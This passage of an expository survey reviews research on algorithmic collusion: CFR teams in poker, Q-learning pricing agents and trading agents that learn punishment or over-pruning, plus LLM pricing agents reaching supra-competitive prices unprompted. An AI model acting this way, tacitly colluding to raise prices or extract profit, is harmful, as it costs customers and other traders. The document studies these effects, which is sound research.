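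Farina and colleagues treated the team as a single player who first draws a complete plan for one partner and then plays the other partner's hand. This turns the problem into a two-player zero-sum game between the team and its victim, so the usual guarantees hold again. Their algorithm repeatedly computes each side's best reply to the other's average play so far. It solved three-player versions of Kuhn's game with up to seven cards, and came close to a solution in small versions of Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker with two betting rounds. The team broke even or won in 16 of the 21 combinations of game and seating order. In the smaller Leduc game, it gained between 0.15 and 0.23 per hand, depending on the victim's seat.

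The computation is hard. In that Leduc game, getting within 1% of the solution took about an hour and a half, and getting within 0.5% took more than a day. *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) later presented faster methods for the same problem, in which the team again draws a joint plan before play begins.

This is strong evidence of ability, but we can infer little from it about what independent programs would do. The researchers gave the team a shared payoff, so no partner had a reason to cheat and no punishment was necessary. Competing firms keep their own profits. The closest match in a market would be a single owner running several trading programs for their combined profit, or firms that had agreed to share the proceeds. In both cases, people would have arranged the coordination.

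### What a solver would need in order to collude

Independent solvers would have no reason to compete less aggressively unless their models included later rounds. Some trading tasks involve later rounds anyway. For example, a program that spreads a large purchase over a day must account for how each order affects the price of the next, so its developers will probably model the day as one long game.

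The program would also need a memory of past prices or other evidence of what rivals have done. Without it, the program would treat a rival who had just cheated the same as one who had not, and cheating would go unpunished.

Restraint is also profitable only if rivals respond to it. If one trader in the two-trader game cuts back to 1/4 while the other keeps buying 1/3, the first trader's profit falls from 0.111 to 0.104 and the other's rises to 0.139. A solver that correctly models a rival who never reacts would therefore not cut back.

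Finally, the program has to learn the punishment. A program that keeps learning while it trades could discover that undercutting leads to a price war, though each experiment would cost money. A program with a frozen strategy can punish only if it learned to do so in training, which means that self-play must have reached a collusive equilibrium before the firm switched the program on.

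## Pricing simulations: what Q-learning agents do when they set prices

Theory does not settle what programs do when they remember a rival's last price and plan for its reaction. The largest body of evidence comes from simulations in which Q-learning programs set shop prices. Two such programs, each instructed only to maximize its own profit, usually end up charging far more than the competitive price. Several research teams have reproduced this result, but they disagree about whether it is collusion.

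### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every action. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking action *a* in situation *s* and choosing the best-rated actions afterwards. After each round, the program updates a single entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

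Here π is the profit the agent just earned, *s′* is the situation that followed, δ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, the weight given to new experience.

Suppose two sellers both charged 1.78 in the last round, which earns each of them 0.322 per round. With δ = 0.95, earning that forever is worth 6.44, and this is the program's estimate for staying at 1.78. It rates a cut to 1.62 slightly higher, at 6.60, so it cuts. The rival is still charging 1.78, and the program earns 0.354. But the rival tends to respond to cuts with lower prices, so the best entry in the row for the new situation is only 6.20. With α = 0.15, the new estimate for cutting is

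$$0.85\times 6.60+0.15\times(0.354+0.95\times 6.20)\approx 6.55$$

The estimate fell even though the cut raised the program's immediate profit. If the same thing happens three more times, the estimate drops below 6.44 and the program stays at 1.78. Q-learning can therefore learn to avoid undercutting without any instruction about rivals or price wars.

A program that always took the best-rated action would learn nothing about the others, so it also has to experiment. Under the usual rule, called ε-greedy, it picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the best-rated one. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let ε shrink over time as $e^{-\beta t}$ in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their main experiment β was 0.000004, so the programs were still choosing about two thirds of their prices at random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2%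 after a million.

Unlike CFR, Q-learning has no model of the game and learns only about the action it took. It stores values instead of regrets. When it isn't experimenting, it takes the action with the highest current value instead of randomizing or using a strategy averaged over past rounds.

Q-learning also lacks CFR's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games. It can find the best strategy in an environment that follows fixed rules, but a rival that is also learning keeps changing how the environment responds. The programs may therefore never settle on stable strategies, let alone reach an equilibrium.

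### The experiment that started the debate

Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers with slightly different products. Each product costs 1 to make, and customers can also buy nothing. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first one's share of customers is

$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

Under this logit demand, a price cut attracts many, but never all, of the rival's customers. The competitive price is about 1.47, and each seller earns 0.223 per round at that price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each.

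The programs chose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Their choices depended only on the two prices from the previous round, which makes 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 entries. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. A session normally ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 consecutive rounds.

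To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain, which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller at the end of a session, and $\pi^N$ and $\pi^M$ are the competitive and monopoly profits. The average gain was 85% in the main experiment and stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When an extra competitor entered and left the market at random, it fell below 60%.

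Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs were colluding by removing the conditions that collusion needs. Programs without memory had only a small profit gain. Programs that gave little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35) had a profit gain of only 16%, much of which came from the spacing of the available prices.

In the best-known test, the researchers waited until a session had ended, forced one program to cut its price to the level that would earn it the most in that single round, and then let both programs follow their learned strategies again. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. For example, a program that had been charging 1.78 dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of its rival's cut. The price war made the initial cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the program that had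 been forced to cut lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude, with punishment to deter cheating and forgiveness to end the price war.

### Punishment or a failure to learn

Other economists suspected that the programs had simply learned badly. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin blamed imperfect exploration, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025). John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes focused on how Q-learning updates only one estimate at a time. They found that short-sighted programs priced competitively once they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged.

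*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how such programs can keep prices high without any punishment. Suppose two programs without memory can each either hold back or compete. While both hold back, their estimates of the profit from holding back stay high. Occasional experiments show that competing earns more when the rival holds back, so one program switches to competing and the other soon follows. Their estimates of the profit from competing then fall, because both are now competing. Neither program has updated its estimate for holding back very often in the meantime, so that estimate still reflects the period when both held back. Holding back therefore looks attractive again, and both return to it.

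Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They prove that it disappears if an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for example by calculating what the untried actions would have earned.

Calvano and his co-authors replied in 2023 by distinguishing genuine collusion, in which the threat of a price war makes undercutting unprofitable, from spurious collusion, in which undercutting would be profitable but the programs have not learned this. They classified their 2020 results as genuine because a price cut set off a price war and because prices depended on the weight the programs gave to future profits. One example they gave of spurious collusion was programs that start with overly optimistic estimates.

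The most thorough check so far partly supports both sides. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched off learning and repeated the forced price cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of them, so the pattern Calvano found is real.

However, the same price war usually followed when the researchers forced a program to *raise* its price, as Epivent and Lambin had reported. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible situations led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so the pair would recover from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen almost the same thing in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that cooperation was robust. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that even pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices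 70% of the time. Trained pairs did so more often and faster, but a return to high prices is still weak evidence of a learned punishment.

The forced price cut lasts one round, after which the cheater returns to its old strategy. A more damaging result comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who held each program's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable long-run plan against it. That plan raised profit by 17.5% on average, and only one pair had both programs already doing the best they could against each other.

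Calvano and colleagues had counted about half their sessions as equilibria. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the earlier check, which they read as covering only one-step improvements. They also trained their programs under a slightly different procedure, but the average gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained under the original stopping rule.

The price war makes the simplest form of cheating, a one-round price cut, unprofitable, so the collusion is genuine against such a cut by the 2023 definition. The collusion is spurious against a well-planned cut, since the high price survives mainly because neither program learns that better strategy.

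### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

At the mid-range settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, a session took 850,000 rounds on average. At one price change per hour, that is 97 years, and the seller would charge random prices for much of that time. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how Q-learning works and argued that it would not easily lead to collusion in practice. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, add that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

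The objection is weaker for trading, since 850,000 rounds take less than ten days at one decision per second. Calvano and colleagues make a similar point about financial markets, but warn that their model of demand does not describe those markets. They also found that profits begin to rise long before the programs' strategies stabilize. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced class of algorithms can learn collusive strategies in the same simulated market much sooner, although only in some runs.

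A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, to avoid the cost of learning in the live market. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) recommends self-play for this, on the grounds that it produces strategies that work against many different opponents. Self-play works in poker, but two sellers have to coordinate, and each pair may learn to do so in its own way.

Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing programs from different sessions and letting them keep learning. The profit gain fell at once from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

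*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) switched learning off before introducing the new rival, as a firm might if it wanted predictable behaviour. Collusion broke down completely, and prices were close to the competitive level. The programs had overfitted: their strategies relied on peculiarities of the rival they had trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in 2,000 random pairings, where prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Prices fell just as far when both programs were used to charging the same high price, so a shared price level was not enough to sustain collusion. Each program had also learned how to react to a disturbance, and those reactions worked only with its original partner.

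Eschenbaum and colleagues did find a way to keep prices high after a change of rival, at least in some versions of the market. They gave each program its own last price but not its rival's, which forced it to learn simpler patterns. A frozen program of this kind cannot punish a rival's price cut because it has no data on the rival's price, so something other than punishment must keep its prices high. But the result means separately trained programs could keep prices high if their developers made similar design choices. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore advise regulators to look for coordination between firms on algorithm design.

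### A proof for self-play

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learning can reach a collusive equilibrium in one simple game, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. For sellers in a market, cooperating means holding back from competition and defecting means competing. Suppose each seller earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a seller that defects alone earns 4 and leaves the other with nothing. In a single round, a seller earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

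The proof concerns a strategy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates after any round in which both players did the same thing and competes after any other round. If one seller cheats, both compete for one round and then cooperate again. The cheater gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating doesn't pay if a dollar in the next round is worth more than 50 cents today. Pavlov is an equilibrium even in situations the players never expect to reach, a stronger property than most of Calvano's sessions had.

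The programs can get there from constant competition. Take a discount factor of 0.6 and suppose that the program starts with these estimates:

| After a round in which both | Estimate for competing | Estimate for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| competed | 5 | 4 |
| held back | 6.5 | 6 |

At first, both sellers compete every time. Endless competition is worth only 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the estimate of 5 falls. Once it is below 4, both sellers switch to holding back after a round of competition. They still compete after a round of restraint, so they alternate between the two. The estimate of 6.5 then falls towards 4.375, and once it drops below 6, the sellers hold back after restraint as well. Both now hold back in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises towards its true value of 7.5.

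This works only if the initial estimates for holding back are optimistic, within specific limits, and the learning rate and amount of exploration are small. In simulations, programs that explored 20% of the time never learned to cooperate. Most importantly, both players must use the same table. They then change their strategies at the same moment, so neither learns that holding back earns nothing against a rival who is still competing.

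Bertrand and colleagues call this last condition the main limitation of their analysis. They cite other researchers' simulations in which players with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, but they have no proof for that case. In their own experiments, again in self-play, a neural network replaced the table and also learned the Pavlov strategy.

The proof also makes it harder to separate genuine from spurious collusion. The programs start holding back because their estimates are too optimistic, which is how Calvano and his co-authors explained spurious collusion. But they end up in a real equilibrium, where cheating is unprofitable.

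### Neural networks and language models

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so experience with one price also informs the program's estimates for similar prices. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes work by Matthias Hettich in which a deep Q-network (DQN), the neural version of Q-learning, reached collusive prices faster than the table-based version did. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that both DQN and PPO, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, could charge prices above the competitive level without instructions to do so.

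More advanced learning algorithms can collude less. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) compared table-based Q-learning with three deep methods in several markets. Table-based Q-learning was the most prone to high prices, and PPO was the least prone. PPO also moved towards competitive prices in the markets studied in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026).

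Programs of unequal ability may not collude. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which DQN faced ordinary Q-learning, which learns more slowly, and exploited it instead of cooperating.

Firms can also use language models to set prices, and the outcome depends heavily on the setup. Sara Fish and colleagues found that these models reached high prices without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) found that small changes in the prompt made a large difference, and that prices rose when researchers inserted worries about a price war into a model's reasoning. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that models kept prices high against each other when they set one price per round and saw the full history of rivals' prices. Models that worked from summaries and chose a set of price probabilities for the next 25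 rounds moved towards competitive prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that models of different sizes could still collude, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. A simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost.

### What carries over to a poker solver

CFR should not produce the high prices that result from poor learning. Spontaneous coupling depends on out-of-date estimates for rarely used actions, which CFR avoids. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested regret matching, the rule at the centre of CFR, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. It learned to price competitively, as the theory for one-round games predicts. Pairs of algorithms that calculated the profit from every price reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from the prices they charged took a median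 of 600,000.

Those algorithms did not plan for a rival's future reactions. A solver whose game tree covers many rounds would, but none of these simulations tested one. It would probably find the profitable plan that Q-learning misses and exploit a Q-learning rival whose strategy is frozen, instead of settling for the high price. Two solvers could sustain high prices only with a punishment that makes every form of cheating unprofitable, as Pavlov's does. That arrangement would be harder to reach than the loose ones in the Q-learning studies, but more stable.

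The experiments with unfamiliar rivals are the most relevant to how firms would use a solver. If two trading firms each trained a solver in self-play and then fixed its strategy, the Q-learning results suggest that most of the restraint learned in training would disappear when the programs traded against each other. A solver might keep somewhat more of it, because it trains on more of the situations that a new rival could create. The firms could also let their programs keep learning in the market. Calvano's rematched programs needed tens of thousands of rounds to restore high prices. That would take years in a shop that changes prices hourly, but less than a day for a trading program that updates its quotes every second.

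## Trading simulations: when learning agents hold back from competing

A shop can look up its rival's price, but a trader usually sees only the market price, which noise orders also move. This should make collusion harder to sustain among traders, yet simulated traders still earn profits above the competitive level in many markets. Some do so by punishing rivals who trade too aggressively, but only where prices are almost free of noise. Others earn these profits without punishing anyone, as a result of flawed learning.

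### A market with two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, ran the most detailed experiment. They extended a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which informed traders hide among noise traders. In every period, the participants trade a new asset that pays out its true value at the end of the period, much like an option about to expire. There are four kinds of participant:

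- Two speculators know the true value before they trade.
- A noise trader places a random order.
- A group of investors ignores the news. They buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise trader's orders, but not who placed them, and sets one price for everybody. It tries to keep both its inventory and its pricing errors small, using data from the last 10,000 periods.

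Let *n* be the news, meaning the gap between the asset's true value and its long-run average. If the speculators order $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the noise trader orders *u*, the price moves away from the average by $\lambda(x_1+x_2+u)$, and the first speculator earns

$$x_1\big[n-\lambda(x_1+x_2+u)\big]$$

Apart from the noise, this is the two-trader game in which competitors each buy 1/3 and cartel members each buy 1/4. In the main experiments, the investors who ignore the news absorb most of the orders, so λ is only about 1/500. When the news is worth 1, each competitor orders about 167 units and each cartel member orders 125.

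The speculators were Q-learning programs. Each program's inputs were the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. It had no information about its rival's orders or how the market set prices. It needed the previous value because a high price suggests excessive trading only if the asset's value did not justify it. Each program's table had 46,500 entries, one for every combination of 10 possible values for each of the two assets, 31 price levels and 15 order sizes. The order sizes ranged from slightly below the cartel's to slightly above the competitive one.

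Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. A session ended only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million consecutive periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

### A small restraint with most of the reward

With little noise, the programs captured about three quarters of the gap between competitive and cartel profit. Their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because a full cartel would earn just an eighth more than two competitors. The profit curve is flat near the cartel's quantity, so two speculators can capture three quarters of the gap by cutting their orders by an eighth, which is half the cut a full cartel would make.

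Each speculator earned about 54 per period. The investors who ignored the news lost about 108, while the noise trader and the market maker roughly broke even. Collusion accounts for only a small part of that loss. If the speculators had earned a tenth less, as they would under competition, these investors would still have lost about 98.

### Punishment triggered by the price

To find out what kept profits high, Dou and colleagues disturbed the market after the programs had settled. In one test they added an unexpected noise order, which moved the price in the same direction as excessive trading would. An extra order 0.25% the size of a speculator's usual order did not change what the programs did next. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% made both programs trade more aggressively in the following period, by similar amounts. The programs reacted less strongly one period later, and then held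 back again.

This is the pattern of a price-trigger strategy, in which speculators respond the same way to any price movement past a threshold. On average, the reaction matched a theoretical strategy in which speculators return to competitive trading after about a third of suspicious prices.

In another test, the researchers forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for one period. It earned more than usual and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

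The most informative test removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, and their extra profit fell to zero. Removing the price also left each program a much smaller table to fill, so the profit may have fallen simply because the programs learned better. But the extra profit also rose with the weight the programs gave to future earnings, as expected if the threat of punishment sustains it.

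The punishments may still be less effective than they look. Both disturbances resembled cheating, so the tests do not show whether the programs would also react to unusual restraint, as the pricing programs usually did. Dou and colleagues report that their speculators could not gain from small changes in strategy, but the outcome is not a full equilibrium. A rival that planned further ahead might therefore do better than either program.

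The programs arrived at this strategy without any reasoning about rivals. While both still traded mostly at random, large orders earned the most, so both began to trade aggressively. This reduced the profit from large orders, and the programs gradually lowered their estimates of it. Eventually, the programs rated small orders higher after periods in which the price had reacted only moderately to the news. When both then chose small orders, the price again reacted moderately, which recreated the same situation and reinforced the choice. After a strong price reaction, aggressive trading remained the best-rated action, and that became the punishment. Bertrand's proof for the prisoner's dilemma follows a similar path, in which falling estimates for competing also led two programs to cooperate.

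### How little noise it takes to prevent this

In these experiments, "low noise" means almost no noise. The noise trader's order had a standard deviation of 0.1 units, while a speculator's typical order was more than 100 units. The price therefore revealed the speculators' combined trading almost perfectly.

The punishments explained most sessions when the noise was below about 3 units, or 2% to 3% of a typical order. They had largely disappeared by about 20 units, because deviations were then hard to distinguish from chance. In the two-trader game, if both speculators have gone halfway to the cartel's quantity, the most profitable one-period deviation adds about 24 units to a typical order.

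Price-trigger strategies also need many investors who ignore the news. When there are few such investors, the market maker focuses on setting an accurate price, using what it can learn from the total order. Informed speculators must then trade cautiously to hide what they know. Their orders are small compared with the noise, so they can tell little from the price about whether a rival has cheated. Dou and colleagues proved that no price-trigger equilibrium exists in such a market, whatever the absolute level of noise, and none appeared in their simulations.

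Most real trading is probably closer to these noisier cases. In a busy stock, a firm's orders arrive among those of thousands of others, and market makers work hard to infer information from the orders.

### When noise discourages large orders

The programs also earned supra-competitive profits in noisy markets. When the noise was about as large as a speculator's typical order, each speculator again earned about 54 per period. But when the researchers forced one speculator to trade more aggressively, the other did not react. How much weight the programs gave future profits also made almost no difference, so something other than punishment was keeping the orders small.

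Dou and colleagues traced the effect to the way Q-learning handles bad luck. Suppose that a cautious order always earns 10, while an aggressive one either earns 31 or loses 9, with equal probability. The aggressive order is better, with an average of 11. A program with a learning rate of 0.1 starts with accurate estimates of both and chooses the aggressive order. If it loses, the new estimate is

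$$0.9\times 11+0.1\times(-9)=9$$

This is below 10, so the program switches to the cautious order and stops collecting evidence about the aggressive one. A win would have raised the estimate to 13, which is too high, but the program would then have kept placing aggressive orders and corrected the mistake. Two losses in a row would have lowered the estimate to 8.8, and the program would have switched anyway. The program corrects an estimate that is too high as it keeps placing aggressive orders, but it corrects one that is too low only if it happens to experiment. As experiments become rarer, the program is increasingly likely to end up with the cautious order.

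This affects large orders most because noise changes the price of every unit in the order. Each program trades less than would be most profitable for it, which leaves a better price for the other. When both trade too little, both earn more than they would under competition.

Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning because the programs discard aggressive strategies too early. They describe it as collusion through "artificial stupidity", unlike the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategies. Their definition of collusion requires only that the speculators earn profits above the competitive level and that each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion in Calvano's terms. Nothing would stop a better-trained competitor from placing larger orders.

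Yang (2025) compares the bias to risk aversion in workshop slides discussing the paper, also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In Yang's own simulations of a currency crisis model, Q-learning speculators similarly attacked a currency less often than theory predicts.

Extra profits were therefore highest when noise was at its lowest or highest. Goldstein's later summary of the work, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, says that collusion appears when noise is low or high, "but not in the middle". The original paper, however, reports some extra profit throughout the range.

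### Effects on other traders

Under both mechanisms, the programs' restraint reduced the information in orders, left prices further from true values and made the market less liquid. In this model, lower liquidity means that the market maker had to absorb more of each noise order.

In the low-noise experiment, two competing speculators move the price by two thirds of the news. If both go halfway to the cartel's quantity, the price moves by only 58% of the news, and the pricing error grows from 33% to 42%. In both kinds of market, increasing the number of speculators from two to nine reduced their share of the cartel's extra profit and made prices more accurate, although in the low-noise market profits began to fall only with the fourth speculator.

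Who loses money depends on how much noise there is in the market. In the noisy market, the investors who ignored the news lost 88 per period and the noise trader lost 20. With even more noise, those investors gained about 16, because their simple rule of buying low and selling high now made money at the expense of the noise trader, who lost about 125.

### Market makers

The learning programs in these experiments traded on information, but in other studies they set the quotes. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo simulated Q-learning market makers that cannot tell informed customers from noise traders, as in the example of the share worth 110 or 90 dollars. According to Yang, the programs did not undercut each other. Dou and colleagues note that these market makers had no memory of past prices, so they could not have punished a rival that cut the spread. Their wide spreads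 must have had another cause, probably poor learning. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) lists a 2024 study by Cont and Xiong among those reporting related behaviour in simulated trading, including markets where dealers compete for customers.

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way for traders to gain together. Its model has one market maker, who decides how strongly the price reacts to each order, and one customer, who decides how much to trade. Both value their holdings at the current market price. If the market maker holds 60 shares and the customer 40, a purchase that raises the price by a dollar adds 60 dollars to the value of the market maker's holdings and 40 dollars to the customer's. The trade itself only exchanges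 shares for cash of equal value. Both therefore benefit when the price rises easily after purchases and hardly falls after sales.

Foscari and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, programs that adjust their strategies in small steps towards higher profit reach such a pattern in finite time. The price then keeps moving further from the asset's fundamental value. The incentive disappears when total holdings are zero, as in a prediction market, where every bet on an outcome has an equal bet against it. The two sides in this model are not rivals holding back from competing, and their gains exist only on paper until somebody sells. Foscari and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept that leaves out the forces that would normally bring the price back. For a trading firm, the main lesson is that rewarding a program for the market value of its portfolio also rewards it for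 high prices.

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) found competition instead in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition without Collusion*. They trained market makers with the learning method PPO. One that learned without a rival quoted an average spread of 4.96. A second, trained against the first and rewarded only for its own profit, quoted 4.19. Another, rewarded for its rival's losses, captured much of the order flow and narrowed spreads.

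This is weak evidence that market makers will compete, because the design left little room for collusion. The programs saw the time, the market's mid-price and their own cash and inventory, but not their rival's quotes. They also trained against a rival whose strategy was fixed, so it could not learn to reward restraint. And a program that profits from its rival's losses is playing a zero-sum game, in which the two cannot both gain by colluding.

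### Selling at the same time

A fund that wants to sell a large holding usually spreads the sale over time, because each order pushes the price down. If another fund is selling the same asset, each has an incentive to sell before the other lowers the price. Both would do better if they sold at a steady pace.

Koulouris and Campajola simulated this with two sellers, who each had ten steps to sell 100 units, with the price starting at 10. By their formulas, sellers in the competitive equilibrium sell about 19 units each in the first step and only 4 in the last. Price pressure costs each seller about 13.7, on a holding worth 1,000. If both sell 10 units in every step, that cost falls to 13.0. Cooperation can therefore save at most about 5% of the trading cost in this market.

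Fabrizio Lillo and Andrea Macrì had found that two deep Q-learning programs achieved costs below the competitive level in a similar game. Koulouris and Campajola changed three features of the design that might have helped those programs cooperate. They made both sellers move at the same time, stopped centring the programs' experiments on the steady schedule, and let each seller's orders affect the other's price immediately.

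Under these conditions, programs given only the current price, the time and their own remaining holding stayed close to the competitive outcome. Giving the current price more influence on their decisions did not change this. But when the programs were also given all earlier prices and their own earlier trades from the same sale, both sellers' costs fell below the competitive level in most runs. Many different sequences of trades can lead to the same current price, so only the price history shows when the other seller was selling quickly. The programs never reached full cooperation, even after six times as much training.

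Koulouris and Campajola then looked for punishment in a second study, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026). They trained ten pairs of PPO programs with access to the price history, and all ten beat the competitive outcome. They then trained a new program to exploit these sellers' usual schedule and forced one of the original programs to copy its first trade. From the next step onwards, the other seller sold faster, while the deviating program still had most of its holding left. The resulting loss exceeded the gain from deviating in all 10,000 test cases.

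The result is notable because PPO was the method least prone to collusion in the pricing simulations, but it is narrow. The researchers tested one deviation, lasting a single step, in a market with almost no random price movement. The programs' reactions were small, well under one unit per step. Other schedules would also have earned the punisher more while hurting the deviator less.

Koulouris and Campajola report that Jakub Seredyński and Georgios Tsaousoglou (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated electricity markets. After a forced deviation, the programs bid aggressively for a while and then recovered, but only in some market configurations.

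Across these studies, clear punishments appeared only when the programs had information about past prices and the market had little noise:

| Study | Learning programs | Memory | Market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Q-learning speculators | Last price and value | Little noise, many investors who ignore news | High profits, with punishment |
| Dou and colleagues | Q-learning speculators | Last value only | Same | Competitive profits |
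| Dou and colleagues | Q-learning speculators | Last price and value | Much noise, or few investors who ignore news | High profits, no punishment |
| Colliard, Foucault and Lovo | Q-learning market makers | None | Informed and noise traders | No undercutting |
| Foscari and colleagues | One market maker and one customer, improving in small steps | Current price and holdings | Positive total holdings | Overpricing |
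| Wang and colleagues | PPO market makers | None of rival's quotes | Rival with fixed strategy | Narrower spreads |
| Lillo and Macrì | Deep Q-learning sellers | Not the full price history | Two large sales | Costs below competitive level |
| Koulouris and Campajola | Deep Q-learning sellers | Current price only | Two large sales, little noise | Close to competitive |
| Koulouris and Campajola | Deep Q-learning sellers | Prices and own trades | Same | Costs usually below competitive level |
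| Koulouris and Campajola | PPO sellers | Prices and own trades | Same | Costs below competitive level, with punishment |

### Is this just how markets work?

The commentator Aaron Brown (2025), who is not the Brown who helped build Libratus, objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* to the word "collusion", which Dou and colleagues use in some form 322 times. Brown argues that collusion means a secret agreement, and the paper's own abstract says there was no agreement, communication or intent.

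This is a fair point about ordinary language, and it applies most strongly to over-pruning, where two programs trade too cautiously. But the price-trigger result is tacit collusion, which by definition involves no agreement. Any large trader holds back to avoid moving the price, and the competitive benchmark already includes that. The programs held back further, and stopped doing so when the price suggested that somebody had traded too much.

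Yang asks whether the programs have "learned" the economic principles that their behaviour resembles. They do not understand these principles, and Dou and colleagues describe the process as pattern recognition. It matters more to the traders who lose money whether the behaviour would persist outside the simulation.

### Training time and realism

A more serious problem, which Yang also raises, is how much training the programs need. One period in the model covers the whole life of an asset, because the programs need to know what it turned out to be worth. With options that expire daily, even the fastest experiment would take more than 50,000 years. If a period lasted only a second, the experiments would take between eight months and almost 1,600 years of uninterrupted trading. In Calvano's simulations, profits rose well before strategies settled, so the programs here may also have started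 to hold back long before they met the strict stopping rule. Still, no firm could train programs this way in a live market, especially since market conditions, which stayed the same throughout the simulation, would change in the meantime.

Dou and colleagues agree that training in real time is impractical. They say that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them, as developers of self-driving cars do on virtual roads. Speed is no obstacle in simulation, since the researchers' experiments of 1,000 sessions took at most six hours on 400 processor cores.

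However, programs trained in a simulator to save time would then face unfamiliar rivals. The two speculators in each session learned together, whereas competing firms train their programs separately, so those programs would first meet in the market. In the pricing simulations, programs from different sessions lost most of their extra profit when they met. Price-trigger strategies may be similarly fragile, because two programs with different thresholds could each treat the other's normal trading as cheating. Over-pruning should persist better with unfamiliar rivals because it needs no coordination. Two firms whose simulators produced the same bias would both trade too cautiously from the first day.

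Goldstein argues that external validity, or whether laboratory results hold in the real world, is much less of a concern with software than with people. People who know they are in an experiment may behave differently than they would in the real world, but programs "do not know the difference between the two". This is true of a Q-learning table, which chooses the same order whenever it receives the same inputs.

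But the inputs would differ in a real market, which has different rivals, more noise and changing rules. The simulations show how much such details matter. Hiding one number from the speculators eliminated their extra profit, and showing the sellers a price history let them earn extra profit they had not earned without it. The experiments are reliable evidence about these programs in these simulated markets, but they cannot show how common such conditions are in practice or whether firms use programs of this kind. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms.

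### Poker solvers in the same markets

None of these studies tested CFR, but Dou and colleagues' market is simple enough to predict part of how CFR would behave in it. When investors who ignore the news absorb most of the orders, the price response is nearly constant and the noise averages to zero. The earlier calculation for the two-trader game then applies almost unchanged, so two solvers that treated each period as a separate game would end up placing competitive orders, even if they could see the previous price.

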